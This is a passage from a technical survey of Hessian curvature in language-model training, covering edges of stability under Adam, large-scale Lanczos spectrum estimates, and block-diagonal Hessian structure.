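For large batches, the first term sets the limit, called the deterministic edge, which depends only on the learning rate. For small batches, the second term sets the limit, called the stochastic edge, and halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues cite a theorem by Mulayoff and Michaeli showing that the same two limits, one on $\eta$ and one on $\eta/B$, hold for general quadratic losses.

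To find out which edge applies, Meterez and colleagues froze Adam's divisors at checkpoints during training and replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation. They then multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors between 1/4 and 4 and ran each combination with ten random orders of the data. They stopped each run after a tenth of the token budget or when the loss reached 100.

In the runs with batches of 1 and 64, stability depended on the ratio $\eta/B$, as expected at the stochastic edge. With batches of 1,024 and a decaying learning rate, stability depended on $\eta$ alone. Some checkpoints were unstable at the actual settings, but all were stable at half the learning rate. Most of the training therefore took place within a factor of two of one edge or the other.

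For this experiment, Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature, because otherwise almost every setting diverged after a single spike. Some of these spikes come from rare tokens. While a token is absent from the batches, Adam's divisor for its weights decays toward zero, so when the token reappears, Adam divides its gradient by a very small number.

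In some cases, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made stable training diverge, although according to the theory this change should never make the expected squared error grow. The expected squared error can be a poor guide to whether training diverges because rare events dominate it. For example, if each step multiplies an error by 0 or $-2$ with equal probability, the expected squared error doubles at every step, yet the error eventually becomes zero in almost every run.

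### Negative curvature and larger models

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Cai and colleagues had reported similar results in an earlier workshop abstract for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues used the full Hessian, so they first had to deal with its negative eigenvalues. On a quadratic loss, these make training diverge at any learning rate, but real training stayed stable. They call this the edge of convexity and observed it throughout training. After learning rate warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth of the most positive one in magnitude.

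Cai and colleagues measured the most negative eigenvalue with an iterative method that draws a new batch at each step. Using a single batch would have made it look more negative than it is, because sampling noise widens the spectrum. They then added just enough positive curvature in every direction to cancel the negative eigenvalues and simulated training at different learning rates.

With batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, the simulations began to diverge at learning rates close to the one used in training, for much of the run. With smaller batches they mostly stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. The batch size at which the edge appeared differed among five text collections, and tended to be larger for those where larger batches could also be used in training without a loss in quality. This fits the formula above, in which a single batch size, $v/\lambda^2$, separates the two kinds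 of edge.

Lowering the learning rate moved training away from the edge. After a moderate drop, the curvature could rise until training returned to the edge, but after a large enough drop, training stayed away from it for the rest of the run. Very high learning rates pushed training past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the quadratic approximation was stable only at learning rates up to about a tenth of the actual rate, on average, and the final loss was worse.

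The two groups disagree about small batches. Meterez and colleagues point out that the simulations of Cai and colleagues lasted at most 50 steps. Instability from noise can build up slowly, and an error that grows by 1% per step is only 1.6 times as large after 50 steps. Meterez and colleagues ran their own test for a tenth of the token budget, which is about 290,000 steps at a batch size of 1. The longer test is the better evidence, and it suggests that small-batch training is also near an edge, though crossing that edge takes much longer to have any effect.

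They also disagree about negative curvature. Meterez and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues of $H_P$ were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Cai and colleagues also measured the preconditioned Hessian but found much less negative curvature, and it is unclear why. In Meterez and colleagues' measurements, the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first half of the feed-forward blocks. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, for which Adam's divisor is close to zero. If so, these eigenvalues reflect the optimizer's scaling more than the shape of the loss.

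### Ten steps at 70 and 120 billion parameters

For much larger models, even a few Hessian-vector products take a lot of computation. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger one. He took ten Lanczos steps and did not correct the vectors for rounding errors, because storing them all would have needed too much memory. In a test on a smaller model, 25 uncorrected steps were enough to produce several ghost eigenvalues.

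On a sample of Wikipedia text, the ten points of the estimate ranged from $-82{,}222$ to $21{,}408$. Each eigenvalue of a 70-billion-parameter model has an expected weight of $1.4\times10^{-11}$. Nine of the ten points together had the weight of about 50 eigenvalues, and the tenth, at 0.0145, represented all the others. By the rule of thumb, ten steps cannot resolve eigenvalues smaller in magnitude than about 1% of the largest, or 820 here. That single point could therefore represent an entire power-law tail, and Granziol acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones.

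Ghosts can appear even with ten steps. On news text, one point had less than a ten-thousandth of the weight expected for a single eigenvalue and was very close to another point, so it was probably a ghost. The large negative eigenvalues, however, appeared on both texts. They surprised Granziol because they correspond to directions in which the loss could still fall steeply.

One possible reason for large negative eigenvalues is that the text used in the measurement differs from the text the model was trained on. Granziol found that, for a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the negative eigenvalues disappeared on the model's own training data as he increased the sample size. The large negative eigenvalues remained on Wikipedia text, which he treats as data outside the training set. The choice of text also affects the rest of the spectrum. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, random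 tokens gave a narrow peak at zero without outliers, while news text gave many outliers and a decay resembling a power law.

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev extended the method in February 2026 to OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters. To avoid gathering all the parameters on one machine, they replaced the exact Hessian-vector product with a difference of two gradients,

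$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The step $\varepsilon$ must be small enough for the curvature to stay constant but large enough to limit rounding errors. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, outliers were visible for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The measurement on the 120-billion-parameter model used 0.0001.

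It also used only ten Lanczos steps without correction, on Wikipedia excerpts of 64 tokens. The spectrum again had very large negative eigenvalues. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* interprets them as a sign that the model has not memorized this text and suggests a possible link to hallucination, but calls the plot "only indicative". That caution is justified because OpenAI did not train the model to minimize its loss on such short excerpts, so its weights need not be near a minimum of that loss. Granziol and Juarev also lacked the resources to vary the sample size, and a small sample exaggerates negative eigenvalues.

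Adding more steps would be difficult because storing 1,200 vectors for this model at the precision Meterez and colleagues used would take about 580 terabytes.

### Blocks for single neurons

Many optimization methods treat the Hessian as block-diagonal. They divide the parameters into groups and ignore second derivatives that involve two groups. Two recent results on whether this is justified seem to contradict each other.

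Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, use very small groups, each made up of the weights of one hidden neuron or one output class. For a linear classifier with $k$ classes and cross-entropy loss, the blocks are

$$H_{aa} = \frac1n\sum_i \pi_a(1-\pi_a)\,x_ix_i^\top, \qquad H_{ab} = -\frac1n\sum_i \pi_a\pi_b\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where the probabilities $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ depend on $x_i$. At random initialization each probability is about $1/k$, so an off-diagonal block is smaller than a diagonal one by a factor of about $k$.

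Random matrix theory makes this exact. Both blocks are weighted sample covariance matrices like those in logistic regression, and their mean squared eigenvalue is $(\mathbb E D)^2 + c\,\mathbb E D^2$. With Gaussian inputs and random weights, $\pi_a$ is close to $e^{h}/(k\sqrt e)$ for a standard Gaussian score $h$. Inserting this for large $k$ gives

$$\frac{\|H_{ab}\|_F^2}{\|H_{aa}\|_F^2} \approx \frac{1}{k^2}\cdot\frac{1+e^2c}{1+e\,c},$$

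where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For four samples per dimension and 8,192 classes, the off-diagonal block's norm is about 1/6,300 of the diagonal one's. Even all 8,191 off-diagonal blocks in a row together have only 0.02% of the diagonal block's squared norm.

The blocks of hidden neurons separate more slowly. With squared error, the block that links neurons $i$ and $j$ contains a sum over classes of products of their output weights. These products have random signs and largely cancel, while the squares in a diagonal block add up. The ratio of squared norms is

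$$\frac{1+4c}{4k\,(1+2c)},$$

or $1/(3k)$ at $c = 1/4$. With a thousand classes and a thousand hidden neurons, the off-diagonal blocks in a row together still have a third of the diagonal block's squared norm. The theorem keeps the number of hidden neurons fixed while $k$ grows, so the cancellation always wins in the limit.

This argument corrects an explanation by Ronan Collobert, who first reported the block structure in 2004. He attributed it to cross-entropy, because the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ vanishes as a classifier becomes confident. Dong and colleagues object that this factor multiplies diagonal and off-diagonal blocks alike. Collobert saw no blocks with squared error, but he tested only two classes.

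The theorems cover networks with at most one hidden layer at random initialization, and they leave out the second derivatives that link the two layers. In simulations with cross-entropy loss, these derivatives formed regular stripes at first and faded during training.

### Blocks for whole layers

Granziol and Juarev tested much larger groups on Qwen-0.6B, a trained language model with 28 layers. Each group contains all the parameters of one layer. They drew a random vector $v$ and computed the part of $Hv$ that belongs to layer $b$, first with the full $v$ and then with all components of $v$ outside that layer set to zero. The two results would agree if the layers were independent, but they differed by an average of 94% of the first result's length, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.31.

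These two numbers are consistent. For a random $v$, the contributions of the layer's own block and of the other blocks are nearly perpendicular, so the squared cosine is the own block's share of the squared norm. That share is about 10%, so the expected difference is $\sqrt{1-0.10} = 95\%$. The other 27 blocks contribute the remaining 90%, on average about a third as much each as the layer's own block, which is thus still the largest in its row.

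A second test, on a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters further trained on programming problems, gave an even larger difference, 121%, with an average cosine close to zero. If the two results are perpendicular, a 121% difference means that the second is about 0.7 times as long as the first. For an exact Hessian, the cosine should then also be about 0.7, not zero. Independent errors in the two calculations would explain the mismatch, so this test is only weak evidence of strong coupling between layers.

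| | Dong and colleagues | Granziol and Juarev |
|---|---|---|
| One block | weights of one neuron or class | all weights of one layer |
| Second derivatives ignored | between neurons in the same layer | between layers |
| Network | at most one hidden layer, random weights | 28 layers, trained |
| Data | Gaussian inputs | Wikipedia text |
| Finding | off-diagonal blocks shrink as classes are added | a layer's own block has about 10% of the squared norm |

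The two results are compatible because the first does not cover links between layers and the second does not cover links between neurons within a layer. A method that treats layers separately, as KFAC usually does, relies on the assumption that failed on Qwen. The only direct tension concerns the links between layers, which faded during training in the small simulated networks but are strong in Qwen. The reason may be that a large language model never becomes certain of the next token, so its errors stay much larger than those of a small classifier trained to convergence.

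### What differing blocks mean for Adam

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, train much worse with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) links this gap to block heterogeneity, in which different blocks of the Hessian have very different spectra. Suppose one block has eigenvalues 1 and 2 and another has eigenvalues 1,000 and 2,000. Gradient descent has to use one learning rate for both, so the condition number is 2,000 and shrinking every error a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps. With a separate learning rate for each block, the condition number that matters is each block's own, which is 2, and seven steps are enough.

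If both blocks instead had eigenvalues 1 and 2,000, separate learning rates would not help. The whole Hessian has the same extreme eigenvalues in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell whether Adam has an advantage. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, proves that Adam's rescaling is effective when the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal and its blocks are heterogeneous. He also notes that Adam does worse than gradient descent on random Gaussian quadratics. His optimizer Adam-mini uses the block structure to halve Adam's memory use without losing performance.

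A rescaling of individual parameters can't rotate the axes, however. Podorozhny illustrates this with two matrices that have the same eigenvalues, $L$ and $\mu$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L & 0 \\ 0 & \mu \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12\begin{pmatrix} L+\mu & L-\mu \\ L-\mu & L+\mu \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing each row by its diagonal entry turns the first matrix into the identity. The second matrix has equal diagonal entries, so the same rescaling leaves its condition number at $L/\mu$. In networks that Podorozhny trained to reproduce single images, Adam's rescaling lowered the condition number by factors of 16 to 887.

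Rescaling can help even when layers are strongly linked. For example, two parameters might have curvatures of 1,000 and 1 and a mixed second derivative of 19. In the second parameter's row of the Hessian, 99.7% of the squared norm is off the diagonal, so this parameter would fail the test that Granziol and Juarev applied to Qwen. Yet rescaling lowers the condition number from about 1,560 to 4. Their test used the raw Hessian, so it does not measure how strongly the layers are linked after Adam's rescaling.

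The spectra from Meterez and colleagues show more directly what Adam changes in a language model. With large batches, Adam removes the head of the spectrum that the vocabulary produces, which would otherwise limit the learning rate for all other directions. It does not change the exponent of the tail, so curvature still varies as much among the shallow directions as before.
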